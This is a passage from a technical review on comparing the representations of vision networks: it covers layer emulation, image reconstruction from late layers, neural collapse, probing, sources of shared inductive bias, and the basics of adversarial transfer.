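| Last feature maps | 7 × 7 × 2,048 | 100,352 |
| After averaging each map | 2,048 | 2,048 |

The early block produces more than five times as many numbers as the image contains, so its activations must be highly redundant. For example, *Readout Representation* (2025) reports that images reconstructed from the early and middle layers of VGG19, a convolutional network, stayed faithful even after the activations were heavily disturbed.

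Suppose the early block is the target, and A is another 50-layer ResNet cut after the averaging step. A linear map from A's 2,048 averaged features can span at most 2,048 of the target's 802,816 dimensions, or about 0.3%. A map from the last feature maps, before averaging, could span up to an eighth, but its full matrix would need about 81 billion weights. R² can exceed these shares, because neighbouring positions in an image resemble each other and a few dimensions may hold much of the variation.

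A nonlinear tail can produce outputs outside that subspace, but it can't restore what the averaging removed. If a map's value rises by 1 in the top left corner and falls by 1 in the bottom right, its average stays the same. At 32 bits per number, the 2,048 averages hold at most 65,536 bits, while the raw image takes about 1.2 million, so many possible images must share the same averages. Photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible images, so each one may still have its own set of averages, but a small tail is unlikely to recover a detailed layout from those averages.

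The patch vectors of a Base vision transformer hold 150,528 numbers after every layer, as many as the input image. The network's dimensions therefore don't force it to lose information, unless the experimenter keeps only the class token.

### Rebuilding the image from late layers

One way to find out what a layer retains is to reconstruct the image from its activations. Mahendran and Vedaldi did this for convolutional networks by adjusting an image's pixels until it produced the same activations as the original. Dosovitskiy and Brox later trained a second network to produce the image in a single pass.

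In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to rebuild photographs from the final patch vectors of frozen transformers. They scored how closely the statistics of the rebuilt photographs matched those of the originals, where lower is better. DINOv2 scored 0.49, SigLIP2 0.53 and MAE 0.16, while a widely used network trained to compress and rebuild images scored 0.62. These results count against the common belief that networks trained to recognise content discard appearance. However, the score compares collections of images rather than individual pixels, and the training rewarded realistic pictures, so a decoder could score well by inventing plausible textures, such as fur.

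The last layer does less well when reconstructions are scored pixel by pixel. Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders*, rebuilt photographs from a frozen 24-layer DINOv3. Using the last layer alone, they reached a signal-to-noise ratio of 18.9 decibels, which implies a typical error of about 29 brightness levels out of 255. Adding together the outputs of the last 23 layers raised the ratio to 27.0 decibels, or an error of about 11 levels. *DecQ* (2026) reports a smaller gain for DINOv2, from 19.1 to 22.8 decibels, from using both shallow and deep layers. The last layer evidently supports a recognisable but inexact picture, and earlier layers supply detail that the decoder couldn't extract from the last one.

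The training objective affects how much late layers keep. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) compared SigLIP with SigLIP2, which has the same architecture but also learned to write captions and fill in hidden parts of pictures. SigLIP2's last layer gave better reconstructions at all four image sizes tested, although its training images also differed somewhat. The researchers also found that multiplying every patch vector by one fixed matrix swapped red and blue in the reconstructed picture, which suggests that the last layer keeps colour in a fairly simple form.

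If a decoder $R$ can rebuild the image from a late layer of A, a long enough tail can emulate any layer of B by computing

$$B_{\le j}\big(R(A_{\le k}(x))\big)$$

A long tail can rebuild the image from A's late activations and then run B's first $j$ layers on it, even if A never computed anything resembling B's features. Good emulation from a late cut may therefore show only that A retained the image.

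### What shortcut connections carry forward

The shortcut connections in ResNets and transformers, also called residual connections, add each block's input to its output: $z_{l+1} = z_l + f_l(z_l)$. Over many blocks, this gives

$$z_L = z_k + \sum_{l=k}^{L-1} f_l(z_l)$$

The activations at layer $k$ remain at layer $L$ as one term in a sum, and how well a linear tail can recover them depends on the other terms. If a unit's later updates are uncorrelated with its original value and have the same variance, that unit alone predicts the original with an R² of 0.5. If the updates have three times the variance, the R² is 0.25. But if the updates lie in different directions from the original activations, a linear tail that uses all the units can recover the original exactly.

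In a transformer, this sum runs through all the layers, but in the 50-layer ResNet it breaks at three points where the feature maps shrink. The shortcut at those points passes through a trained layer that also halves the maps' height and width.

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared the size of the shortcut's contribution with that of each block's update. The ratio of shortcut to update was higher throughout the transformer than in the ResNet. In the second half of the transformer, the patch vectors passed mostly through the shortcuts, while the class token changed a great deal. Early and late layers were also much more alike in transformers than in ResNets, as measured by CKA. To test whether the shortcuts were responsible, the researchers trained transformers without shortcuts in one block. The layers before that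 block then had little similarity to the layers after it, and removing the shortcuts from a middle block lowered performance by 4%.

Raghu and colleagues also found that each of the transformer's final patch vectors was most similar to the part of the image at its own position. The ResNet's final features were much less specific to a position. But a transformer that classified images by averaging its patch vectors, instead of using a class token, also had less position-specific features. So how specific the final features are to a position depends on how the network produces its answer as well as on its architecture.

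In their comparison across architectures, the lower half of the ResNet resembled roughly the first quarter of the transformer, and the upper half resembled the next third. The transformer's last layers were unlike any layer of the ResNet. Cutting the transformer at the very end therefore looks like a poor choice when the target is a ResNet, although CKA is an imperfect guide to what a tail can recover.

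A later layer can be similar to an earlier one overall and still lose a particular feature. Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, trained linear probes on every layer of a Base vision transformer that had learned only to classify. One probe detected patches containing a boundary between regions, and another estimated distance from the camera.

| Activations probed | Boundaries, average precision (higher is better) | Distance, average error |
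|---|---|---|
| Before the first layer | 0.46 | 1.13 m |
| Layer 5 | 0.83 | 0.88 m |
| Layer 8 | 0.80 | 0.88 m |
| Layer 12, the last | 0.62 | 0.99 m |
| Layer 12, untrained network | 0.59 | 1.09 m |

By the last layer, the trained network's advantage on boundaries had almost disappeared. A larger, nonlinear probe for distance did even worse there, with an error of 1.26 m, so making the probe more flexible was not enough to recover the information. The larger probe may have overfitted, since there were only 675 training pictures.

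Sanghavi also tested whether the network simply carries distance information forward. He replaced the activations' value along the distance probe's direction with the value from another picture, then applied the probes of later layers. When he changed a middle layer, 76% of the effect remained one layer later, but when he changed an early layer, less than 5% remained after two. Sanghavi concludes that the network partly recomputes distance at each layer, though the effect would also fade if later layers represented distance along a different direction. Either way, finding a feature with probes in both an early and a late layer doesn't show that the network carried it forward unchanged.

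### When a classifier keeps only the class

Classifiers can lose much more than boundaries. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, continued to train networks after they had almost stopped making mistakes on their training images. The variation in the last hidden layer is the sum of two parts:

$$\Sigma_{\text{total}} = \Sigma_{\text{between}} + \Sigma_{\text{within}}$$

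A network's last-layer features vary both between class averages and among images of the same class. Papyan and colleagues found that the variation within classes shrank towards zero as training went on, in three convolutional architectures across seven datasets. The class averages also became equally spaced, the classifier's weights lined up with them, and the classifier came to choose the class with the nearest average. They call this neural collapse.

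If A had collapsed completely, its last hidden layer would give the same activations for every dog. A tail could then do no better than output B's average activations for each of A's classes, which limits its score to

$$R^2_{\max} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}\,\Sigma_{\text{between}}}{\operatorname{tr}\,\Sigma_{\text{total}}}$$

where both quantities now describe B's layer and $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the variances of all its units. If class accounts for 5% of the variation in an early layer of B and 80% in a late one, the limits are 0.05 and 0.8.

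Collapse is rarely that complete. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that in Papyan and colleagues' experiments, within-class variation was about a ten-thousandth of between-class variation for handwritten digits, but exceeded it for ImageNet. Collapse also occurs mainly on the training images, whereas an emulation experiment is better run on new ones.

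Even the little variation that remains can be informative. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as "airplane or dog", and trained a ResNet on the pairs until its features appeared to have collapsed. They then clustered the features within each pair, without using the original labels, and trained a linear classifier on the clusters. The classifier identified the ten original classes with 93% accuracy on test images, about as well as a network trained on all ten.

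Gradient descent would be slow to use variation this small, and the exact formula for a linear map has a similar problem. Ridge regression multiplies the unpenalised weight along a direction of variance $v$ by

$$\frac{v}{v + \alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is the penalty divided by the number of images. With $v = 0.0001$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, only 1% of the weight remains. An experimenter could wrongly conclude that the information is missing. Rescaling A's principal directions to equal variance, or trying much smaller penalties, would help to rule this out.

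### How far back the loss reaches

*A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) notes that collapse develops across the layers of trained networks, with within-class variation falling progressively relative to between-class variation. *The Tunnel Effect* (2023) proposes a sharper division in large networks, where the first group of layers makes the classes linearly separable and the rest, called the tunnel, compress the result and make it less useful for other kinds of images.

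Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, found that how much the late layers keep depends heavily on how a network was trained. They trained 64 networks and probed each layer on datasets the networks had not learned from. In 39 of them, the last hidden layer kept less than 80% of the best layer's accuracy. Training with more classes, larger images, or random cropping and flipping made this drop in accuracy smaller. The last hidden layer kept 78% of the best layer's accuracy on average with cropping and flipping, and 64% without. Among widely used networks trained on the full ImageNet, only the 50-layer ResNet had a tunnel.

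The evidence for transformers is mixed. In 2025, Skean and colleagues reported that the final layer was best in ordinary vision transformers and DINOv2, while Uselis and Oh found middle layers better in ordinary vision transformers, particularly on unfamiliar kinds of images. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026) conclude that deeper layers do worse mainly because the images used for probing differ from those used for training.

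A larger study supports this. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 90,000 probes on 15 vision transformers and 18 datasets. Probing the best place in the network instead of the final output improved accuracy by up to 10 percentage points. The gains tended to be larger on datasets where the final output did worse (rank correlation 0.87). When the researchers corrupted the test images more severely, the best layer moved earlier. The gains are somewhat overstated because the researchers used the test results to choose the best place.

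They also probed different points within each layer. The best point was just after the nonlinear step of the small network that processes each patch vector in 65% of cases, and the layer's output in 6%. There are usually more activations just after the nonlinear step, so a linear probe has more inputs to use. An emulation experiment could cut A there, particularly if B's training images are unlike A's.

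### How a high R² can hide missing features

The trunk may also lack features that the score barely counts. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, studied networks that had to report several features of their input, each through its own output. They measured how strongly a layer represented a feature $f$ by predicting the layer's activations $\phi$ from the feature alone:

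$$R^2_f = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert W f(x) - \phi(x) \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi(x) \rVert^2}$$

Here $W$ is the best linear map, and the activations have an average of zero.

In one experiment, a network learned to report two features of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one entry, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network reported both perfectly on new lists, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in its last hidden layer. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In another experiment, features present in half of the training examples accounted for more of the variation than equally difficult features present in a tenth.

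Vision networks also represented some features more strongly than others, but not always the easier ones. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to name the colour, texture and shape of objects. Convolutional networks without shortcut connections represented colour most strongly, while ResNets favoured shape, although colour was easier for both to learn. The optimiser could also affect the bias. In simple networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units, using one common optimiser produced a slight bias towards the hard feature.

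Suppose that B's layer holds an easy feature with a variance of 9 and a hard one with a variance of 1. A tail that reproduces only the easy feature has an R² of 0.9, compared with 0.1 for a tail that reproduces only the hard one. But B's later layers need both features, so with the first tail they will perform at chance on anything that depends on the hard feature. If A also represents the hard feature weakly, the tail will learn it slowly, and learning it will raise R² only slightly.

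The easy feature also reveals the least about A, because Lampinen and colleagues could decode it with at least 98% accuracy from the last hidden layer of an untrained network. One remedy is to report R² separately for each principal direction of B's activations, though some of those directions may be mostly noise. Another is to train a probe for the hard feature on B's real activations and apply it, unchanged, to the tail's output.

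### Which layers should be easy to emulate

Nobody has measured R² for every combination of target and cut, so the table gives expectations based on the evidence above. It assumes a small tail.

| Target in B | Cut in A | Expected result | Best explanation of a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | Early layer | Good in both architectures | The tail could do much the same from raw pixels |
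| Early layer | Last patch vectors of a transformer | Fair for colour and layout, poor for fine detail | A kept the image's appearance, and the tail recomputed B's features |
| Early layer | ResNet after averaging | Poor | The target varies mainly with class or overall colour |
| Middle layer | Middle layer | Good if the networks learned from similar kinds of images | A computed related features |
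| Late layer | Early layer | Poor | The tail did most of the work itself |
| Late layer | Late layer | Good for broad categories, uncertain within them | A computed the same categories, and perhaps more |

The second and third rows are compatible with Hernandez and colleagues' success in stitching late layers into early positions, because the connecting layers in that work only had to produce correct answers, not reproduce B's activations.

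A high score can mean that A also computed the feature, or that the tail computed it from information A had kept. The second explanation is most plausible for simple features. If B's layer detects edges, a single convolution can compute them from pixels, and a short tail can do the same from any layer of A that still holds a sharp image. A feature that distinguishes dog breeds takes many layers to compute from pixels, so if a single matrix recovers it from A, A's own layers must have done most of the computation.

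For features of intermediate difficulty, an experimenter can attach the same small tail to the raw pixels and then to each of A's layers in turn. If R² rises towards the middle of A, A's layers are doing part of the computation that the target requires. If R² is highest at the pixels and falls from there, A's layers are increasingly degrading the information the tail needs. The experimenter needs to repeat the test on an untrained copy of A, because random layers can also make information easier to use. When Alain and Bengio tested a small network on handwritten digits, untrained layers alone reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

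## Telling shared inductive bias from shared data and shared task

In the best case for emulation, a small tail on A's trunk learns B's hidden layer from a few thousand images, and the same tail on an untrained trunk does much worse. Even then, inferring shared inductive biases requires an argument by elimination, and every step of that argument has a rival explanation.

| Step in the argument | Rival explanation | Comparison that would exclude the rival |
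|---|---|---|
| The tail learns B's layer quickly | B's layer varies mainly with classes that A also learned | Shuffle B's activations within each class |
| The tail's flexibility doesn't explain the speed | The tail could learn almost any target | Give the same tail raw pixels, an untrained trunk or an untrained target |
| Common image statistics don't explain it | Both sets of images contain similar edges, textures and objects | Retrain A on a very different kind of image |
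| A common task doesn't explain it | Both networks had to draw the same distinctions | Retrain A on the same images with different labels |
| Shared biases therefore explain it | Networks with different biases would have matched just as well | Change A's biases, keep its images and labels, and see whether the score falls |

These causes also work together. Convolution suits photographs because an ear looks much the same wherever it appears, so a feature can depend on both a bias and a property of the images. Ruling out the other causes one at a time therefore can't prove that bias is responsible. Only the comparison in the bottom row tests bias directly.

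Tuning speed is the easiest result to misread, because gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the trunk's features vary most. *Representation Alignment in Neural Networks* (2021) found that training aligned these directions more closely with the task's target, most of all in the layers nearest the output. A's late layers should therefore be especially quick to learn anything that varies with A's own classes, whatever biases B has.

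The shuffling test and the controls for the tail's flexibility need only the existing networks and untrained copies of them. Training new versions of A is necessary to test whether shared images, a shared task or shared biases explain the result.

### How different two sets of images can be

Even if A and B share no training images, their images can be very similar. People took the photographs in both ImageNet and Places, usually with the camera level and the subject in focus. In both collections, light mostly comes from above, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, and sharp changes often mark the outlines of things. Edge detectors are therefore useful to a network trained on either. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) point out in *Contravariance Theory* that striped filters that respond to edges appear in the early layers of networks trained on ImageNet. These filters resemble the responses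 of many neurons in the first visual area of the brain's cortex.

"Different data" is therefore a matter of degree.

| Training images for A and B | What the two sets still have in common |
|---|---|
| Two halves of CIFAR-10 | Source, resolution, classes and style |
| Two random halves of ImageNet's classes | Source and style, and many closely related classes |
| ImageNet and Places | Photographs by people, with many of the same objects |
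| ImageNet and medical scans | Smooth regions and edges, but few shapes or objects |
| Photographs and synthetic textures | Only the statistics that the texture generator copies |

Training on Places instead of ImageNet was enough to make late layers hard to interchange in Lenc and Vedaldi's stitching experiment, although the two datasets differ in their classes as well as their images.

The kind of image used for testing also matters. Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, measured CKA between all pairs of 64 vision networks, separately on 23 sets of images. They then checked whether pairs that were relatively alike on one set were also relatively alike on another. The average correlation was 0.756, so the ranking of pairs was fairly stable. But the rankings on pictures of aircraft, diseased retinas and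 tissue samples differed from those on almost every other set. A test that used only everyday photographs could therefore mislead us about which networks are alike.

The more the two networks' training images differ, the more a successful emulation supports shared biases, and the less a failed one counts against them. If A had trained only on tissue samples and could still emulate B on photographs of dogs, shared photographs couldn't be the reason. If it failed, the two networks might still have the same biases, because nothing in A's training would have led it to develop features for dogs. Changing the images usually changes the task too, since tissue samples and photographs need different labels. An objective that uses no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of pictures, would keep the tasks more similar.

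### The same images with different tasks

To study the effect of the task separately, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, made pictures that each had a shape, a digit and a colour. They trained pairs of ResNet-18 networks on the same pictures throughout, but varied which attributes each network learned to name. In some pairs, one network named the shape and the other the digit. In others, each network named two attributes, one of which they shared, or both named all three. CKA rose as the tasks overlapped more.

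The number of classes also rose, from 8 and 10 in the pair with separate tasks to 800 in the pair trained to name everything, so part of the rise in CKA could come from distinguishing more classes. The architecture stayed the same throughout, so the experiment shows that the task matters but can't show how much inductive biases matter.

Li, Vu and colleagues also varied how many training examples two networks shared, using image classifiers, image generators and small language models. Similarity generally rose with the overlap. To compare the causes, they calculated the mutual information between overlap and CKA, which was 0.360 for shared data, 0.566 for shared tasks and 0.747 when both varied together. These figures don't establish that the task has a larger effect than the data, because mutual information measures how reliably CKA changes with overlap, not how far it rises. The task figure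 also comes only from ResNet-18 and the artificial pictures.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, compared how task and architecture affect a network's representations. Each image had one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, and they trained AlexNet and a 50-layer ResNet to name one of these three features. They measured similarity with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares two networks' distances between the same images. Sharing a task made networks much more similar than sharing an architecture did. A trained network was more similar to an untrained one than to one trained on a different task.

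Part of the reason is that training suppressed features the task didn't need. For example, texture was harder to read from a network trained on colour than from an untrained one, although a linear probe could still read it better than chance. If A had learned colours and B textures, a tail tuned to reproduce B's hidden layers might do worse on A's trained trunk than on a random one. The difference in tasks would cause that failure, and it could happen even if the two networks had the same architecture and starting weights.

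### When different tasks depend on the same world

Giving A and B different tasks doesn't fully remove the rival explanation, because both tasks may depend on the same facts. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested this with small transformers trained on 5,075 real cities. The networks saw only code numbers for the cities and the answers to geometric questions, such as the distance between two cities or whether two lines between cities cross. They never saw a map or coordinates. Each of the seven types of question counted as one task.

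Networks trained on a single task arranged the cities quite differently, and even two networks trained on the same task could differ considerably. Networks trained on two or three tasks were much more alike, including pairs with no task in common. Their average CKA reached about 0.85 in the later layers. The architecture was the same in every condition, so it can't by itself explain why networks trained on more tasks were more alike. The cities' positions were relevant to every task, and training on several tasks apparently led the networks to represent those positions in similar ways.

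Vision networks could converge in the same way. Naming objects and naming scenes are different tasks, but both are easier for a network that can separate surfaces and recognise outlines. Huh and colleagues offered this as one explanation for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

A hard task may also leave few ways to succeed. Yamins and Nayebi call this the contravariance principle and prove a version of it for simplified networks, in which each layer is a linear step followed by a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. This function puts a kink in a unit's response where its input crosses zero. Suppose one linear map turns A's activations into B's at one layer, and another does the same at the next layer. Linear maps can't move or remove a kink, so the kinks in the two networks must coincide. Each unit in A that affects the next layer must then match a single unit in B, apart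 from scaling.

If the task requires at least $m$ such units in a layer of $d$ units, the share with a matching partner is at least

$$\frac{m}{d}$$

If each network has 100 units and the task requires 60 of them, at least 60% must match. Yamins and Nayebi also prove that, under further conditions, networks whose final layers are linearly related must be linearly related at every earlier layer. If this result applied to A and B, a linear tail could succeed because both networks had solved the same hard problem.

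The theorems cover networks with few or no spare units, whereas large vision networks tend to have many redundant ones. They also apply to networks with similar layered structures, so the task limits the solutions only in combination with the architecture. Real networks trained on broad tasks don't always converge on similar representations. On ImageNet, Ciernik and colleagues found many pairs of accurate networks with low CKA between them. On narrower datasets, such as pictures of flowers, they found no pairs that were both highly accurate and dissimilar, which fits the idea that fine distinctions leave fewer solutions.

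### Training objectives and architectures in existing networks

The 64 networks that Ciernik and colleagues compared tended to group by training objective, but not by architecture or size. Networks trained to match pictures with captions were the most alike. Networks trained without labels or captions had the most stable pattern of similarities across image sets.

These networks came from different laboratories and differed in several ways at once, so comparing them doesn't show that the objective matters and the architecture doesn't. For example, only networks trained on captions had used the very largest datasets, and none of those had trained on ImageNet alone, so the apparent effect of the objective could partly come from the images. The finding that the objective influences how stable similarities are from one set of images to another also doesn't establish how well one network could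 emulate another.

The objective also complicates the argument, because it is both an inductive bias, in the sense used here, and part of what people mean by a task. With labelled images, the distinction is manageable because the labels are training data and the loss function is a bias. When a network learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures, the loss function creates the task, so no experiment can change one without the other. Anyone who claims shared bias should therefore name the bias, such as convolution or a particular set of starting weights.

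### Architecture and starting weights

Architecture and starting weights are distinct sources of bias, but they can have similar effects. Bencomo and colleagues found that adapted starting weights nearly removed the differences between architectures on a simple concept-learning task. They also tried a harder task, in which networks saw five examples each of 20 handwritten characters and then had to identify new examples. The table gives accuracy for networks trained for 200 steps from random weights and for networks trained for one step from adapted weights.

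| Architecture | Random weights | Weights adapted on all 30 training alphabets | Weights adapted on 12 ancient alphabets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |
| Fully connected | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |

Adapting the weights on all the training alphabets shrank the convolutional network's lead over the transformer from 62 percentage points to 5. Adapting them only on ancient alphabets left a lead of 34 points. The earlier training had given the transformer something like the convolutional network's advantage, but only for characters similar to those it had seen. Every architecture failed badly on an arithmetic task whose test problems were far outside the range of the training problems.

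This suggests a way to separate bias learned in training from bias built into the architecture. On familiar kinds of images, a transformer might emulate a convolutional network well because it has learned the biases that convolution builds in. If the match breaks down on unfamiliar images, but another convolutional network with the same training still matches, the difference probably comes from the architecture.

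### Why untrained networks resemble each other

The language models in *Convergence Without Understanding* were less alike after training than before. As mentioned earlier, their average CKA was 0.864 before training and 0.612 after. The paper compared 14 models on 800 reasoning problems. It concludes that transformers start out similar because they share an architecture, and that training drives them apart.

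CKA alone would be weak evidence for this, because two unrelated layers of 4,096 units would score about 0.84 on 800 problems by the approximate formula given earlier. But the models' neighbour overlap was also higher before training (0.592) than after (0.435). With five neighbours among 800 problems, chance would give an overlap of less than 0.01, so the untrained models really are similar.

It doesn't follow that the untrained models share a useful bias. A wide layer of random weights $W$, suitably scaled, approximately preserves the dot products between its inputs:

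$$\langle Wx, Wx' \rangle \approx \langle x, x' \rangle$$

Two such layers with different random weights give nearly the same table of dot products, because both roughly preserve the arrangement of the inputs. A nonlinear step changes this table, but in much the same way in both networks. Untrained networks can therefore be alike simply because their representations are still close to the input. Training then strengthens some features and weakens others, and networks that differ in these changes become less alike.

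The result only partly carries over to vision. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, the similarity between two untrained networks was 0.619, compared with 0.624 between two networks trained on shape and 0.408 between two trained on texture. So training can make vision networks less similar, depending on the task. Texture was the hardest of the three features to learn, and the networks apparently represented it in more varied ways.

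For emulation, similarity before training is therefore a poor substitute for a shared ability to learn. McNeely-White and colleagues found in their untrained control that random features predict little of what a trained network has learned, no matter how similar two random networks are to each other.

### Passing on biases through activations

Experiments with a method called guidance come closer to changing a bias directly. Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues (2024), in *Training the Untrainable*, trained one network to do a task while making its hidden layers resemble those of a second network, the guide, which stayed frozen. The loss was

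$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \sum_l \big(1 - \mathrm{CKA}(T_l, G_l)\big)$$

where $T_l$ and $G_l$ are the activations of matching layers in the learning network and the guide. If the guide has random weights, it has learned nothing that it could pass on. Any benefit must come from its architecture, its random starting weights or the extra loss itself.

The guide networks were ResNets, and the networks they guided were types that are hard to train on ImageNet. The table shows how often the right class was among a network's top five guesses.

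| Learning network | No guide | Trained guide | Untrained guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 50 layers | 1.7% | 7.5% | 13.1% |
| Fully connected, 3 wide layers | 34.1% | 43.0% | 39.5% |
| Convolutional, 50 layers, no shortcuts | 70.0% | 78.9% | 68.2% |

An untrained ResNet-18 scored 0.24% by itself, below the 0.5% expected from guessing, but it helped both fully connected networks. The benefit came through the hidden layers. MIT EECS's *Guided learning lets “untrainable” neural networks realize their potential* reports that training a network to copy only an untrained teacher's answers failed completely.

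The 50-layer fully connected network still avoided its usual overfitting when the researchers switched off the guide after 150 training steps. The guide had apparently moved the weights to a better starting point. As with Bencomo and colleagues' adapted weights, the network's weights provided some of the benefit that would normally come from a different architecture.

Guided networks also made mistakes like those of their guides. To measure this, the researchers used error consistency:

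$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which two networks are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. Two networks that are each 80% accurate would agree in this sense on 68% of images by chance. If they agree on 84%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. When one fully connected network was guided by a ResNet and another by a vision transformer, their error consistency with each other was about the same as that between the ResNet and the transformer.

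One control makes the explanation less certain. Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues fed an untrained guide random noise while the learning network saw photographs, and the guide still prevented overfitting. They took this to confirm that a bias was passing between the networks, because the guide had no information about the photographs. But it also means the learning network could benefit without copying how a ResNet arranges images.

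The gain may have a simpler cause, which is that the guide keeps different images from producing the same activations. Independent noise samples are all about equally different from one another, so matching the guide's response to them rewards the learning network for keeping its images equally distinct. This could help a 50-layer network that is hard to train, and the noise test used only that network. The 5-point gain in the three-layer network, which could already learn reasonably well, is better evidence that something specific to the ResNet transferred. An untrained, fully connected guide would be a useful further control.

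### Replacing an architecture piece by piece

Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues (2025), in *Network of Theseus (Like the ship)*, went further and replaced a network's parts until none of the original remained. They swapped one layer or block at a time for a different kind and trained the replacements to match the original network's activations. They kept training the earlier replacements as they added new ones. Finally, they trained the fully converted network on labels in the usual way. They compared it with a network that had the new architecture from the start and used the same amount of compute.

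| Conversion | Original network | Converted from trained | Converted from untrained | Trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to fully connected | 69.7% | 62.1% | 60.9% | 40.0% |
| DINOv2 to a version without attention | 81.0% | 72.6% | 70.4% | 68.7% |
| ResNet-50 to ResNet-18 | 76.1% | 73.8% | 71.6% | 68.9% |

In the first row, conversion from a trained ResNet improved ImageNet accuracy by 22 percentage points, and conversion from an untrained one improved it by 21. Almost all of the benefit therefore came without any features learned from photographs. The result for DINOv2 is less clear. When the researchers matched nearest neighbours instead of using CKA, conversion from the untrained network gave 68.2%, slightly worse than training directly.

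The replacement method mattered a great deal. When they froze each replacement before adding the next, the fully connected network reached only 30.7%, because small errors in early layers accumulated. Later layers were also generally harder to match. An emulating tail is in a similar position, since it has to work with whatever the frozen trunk supplies.

These experiments are the most direct tests of whether activations can carry a bias from one network to another, and they make it likely that activations can. They support the claim that a match between activations could in principle reflect a shared bias, but not the inference that a fast match means the bias was already there. The fully connected networks lacked the ResNets' built-in biases and gained some of the benefits of those biases by learning to match the ResNets. A tail that learns to match B may likewise acquire something from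 B that A never had.

The speed of matching is also a misleading sign of shared bias. Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues found that networks usually matched untrained guides faster than trained ones, even when the architectures were very different. A better sign may be that an untrained guide gives no benefit. The convolutional network without shortcuts gained nothing from an untrained ResNet-50, and the researchers suggest that it already had most of the same biases. This is plausible because a trained ResNet-50 did help, so the network could learn from a guide. However, both networks had trained in the same way, and a guide can be useless for other reasons.

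### Letting the data leave the choice open

Shared biases are easiest to detect when the training data can't determine what a network learns. Hermann and Lampinen did this by making two features always occur together. For instance, if every triangle is red and every square is blue, a network can identify the class from either shape or colour. AlexNet and the 50-layer ResNet both came to represent colour much more strongly than shape. When shape was paired with texture, both favoured shape. The labels gave no reason to prefer either feature, so the preference must have come from the way the networks learn from such pictures. It also matched how easily a linear probe could decode the features from untrained networks, with colour easiest, then shape, then texture.

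An emulation experiment could use the same design. A and B would train on separate pictures in which shape and texture always go together, and the tail would then be tested on pictures in which the two vary independently. The tail should reproduce B's activations well if both networks relied on shape, and less well if A relied on texture while B relied on shape. Colour would be a poor feature to use in this test because even an untrained trunk represents it well.

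The experimenter could then change A's bias, for example by first training A to recognise textures and starting from the resulting weights. Suppose A's later pictures and labels stay the same, but the tail's R² is 0.6 with ordinary starting weights and 0.2 with the texture-trained ones. The difference of 0.4 would come from the starting weights. A second experiment could change the architecture instead.

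A preference found this way might not hold for networks trained on ordinary photographs. When Lampinen and colleagues later trained networks to predict colour, shape and texture together, ResNets represented shape more strongly than colour. So which feature dominates can depend on what the network is trained to predict, even within one architecture.

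## What emulation has to do with adversarial examples that transfer

Two networks can seem alike on ordinary photographs because certain features always occur together there. Images that separate those features, including some adversarial examples, can reveal a difference. An adversarial example is an image with a small change, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a network give a wrong answer. A change built to fool one network sometimes fools another, which researchers call adversarial transfer. Testing for transfer shows whether two networks respond alike to changes that hardly ever occur in natural photographs.

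### How a tiny change can fool a network

During training, the gradient shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. The same calculation works for the pixels if the weights stay fixed. For a small change $\delta$ to an image $x$,

$$\ell(x + \delta) \approx \ell(x) + \nabla_x \ell(x) \cdot \delta$$

The dot product adds up the effects of all the changes. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, each of the 150,528 entries in the gradient has a size of 0.001, and no pixel value may change by more than 8/255 (about 0.03). If every change goes in the harmful direction, the loss rises by about 4.7, which cuts the probability of the right class from 90% to less than 1%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the loss by about 0.01.

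A change to the input that follows A's gradient does much harm to B only if B's gradient points in a fairly similar direction. Transfer therefore mainly tests whether two networks have similar gradients, whereas R² compares their activations.

### Features that predict well but break easily

It is not obvious why separately trained networks would share gradients. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that photographs contain patterns that help predict the class but that a tiny change can reverse. Networks learn these fragile patterns along with the ones people use, because training reinforces any pattern that predicts the label.

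Let $y$ be 1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and let a feature $f$ assign a number to each image. The feature is useful if the average of $y f(x)$ is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero under the worst permitted change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta} \; y \, f(x + \delta)\Big] > 0$$

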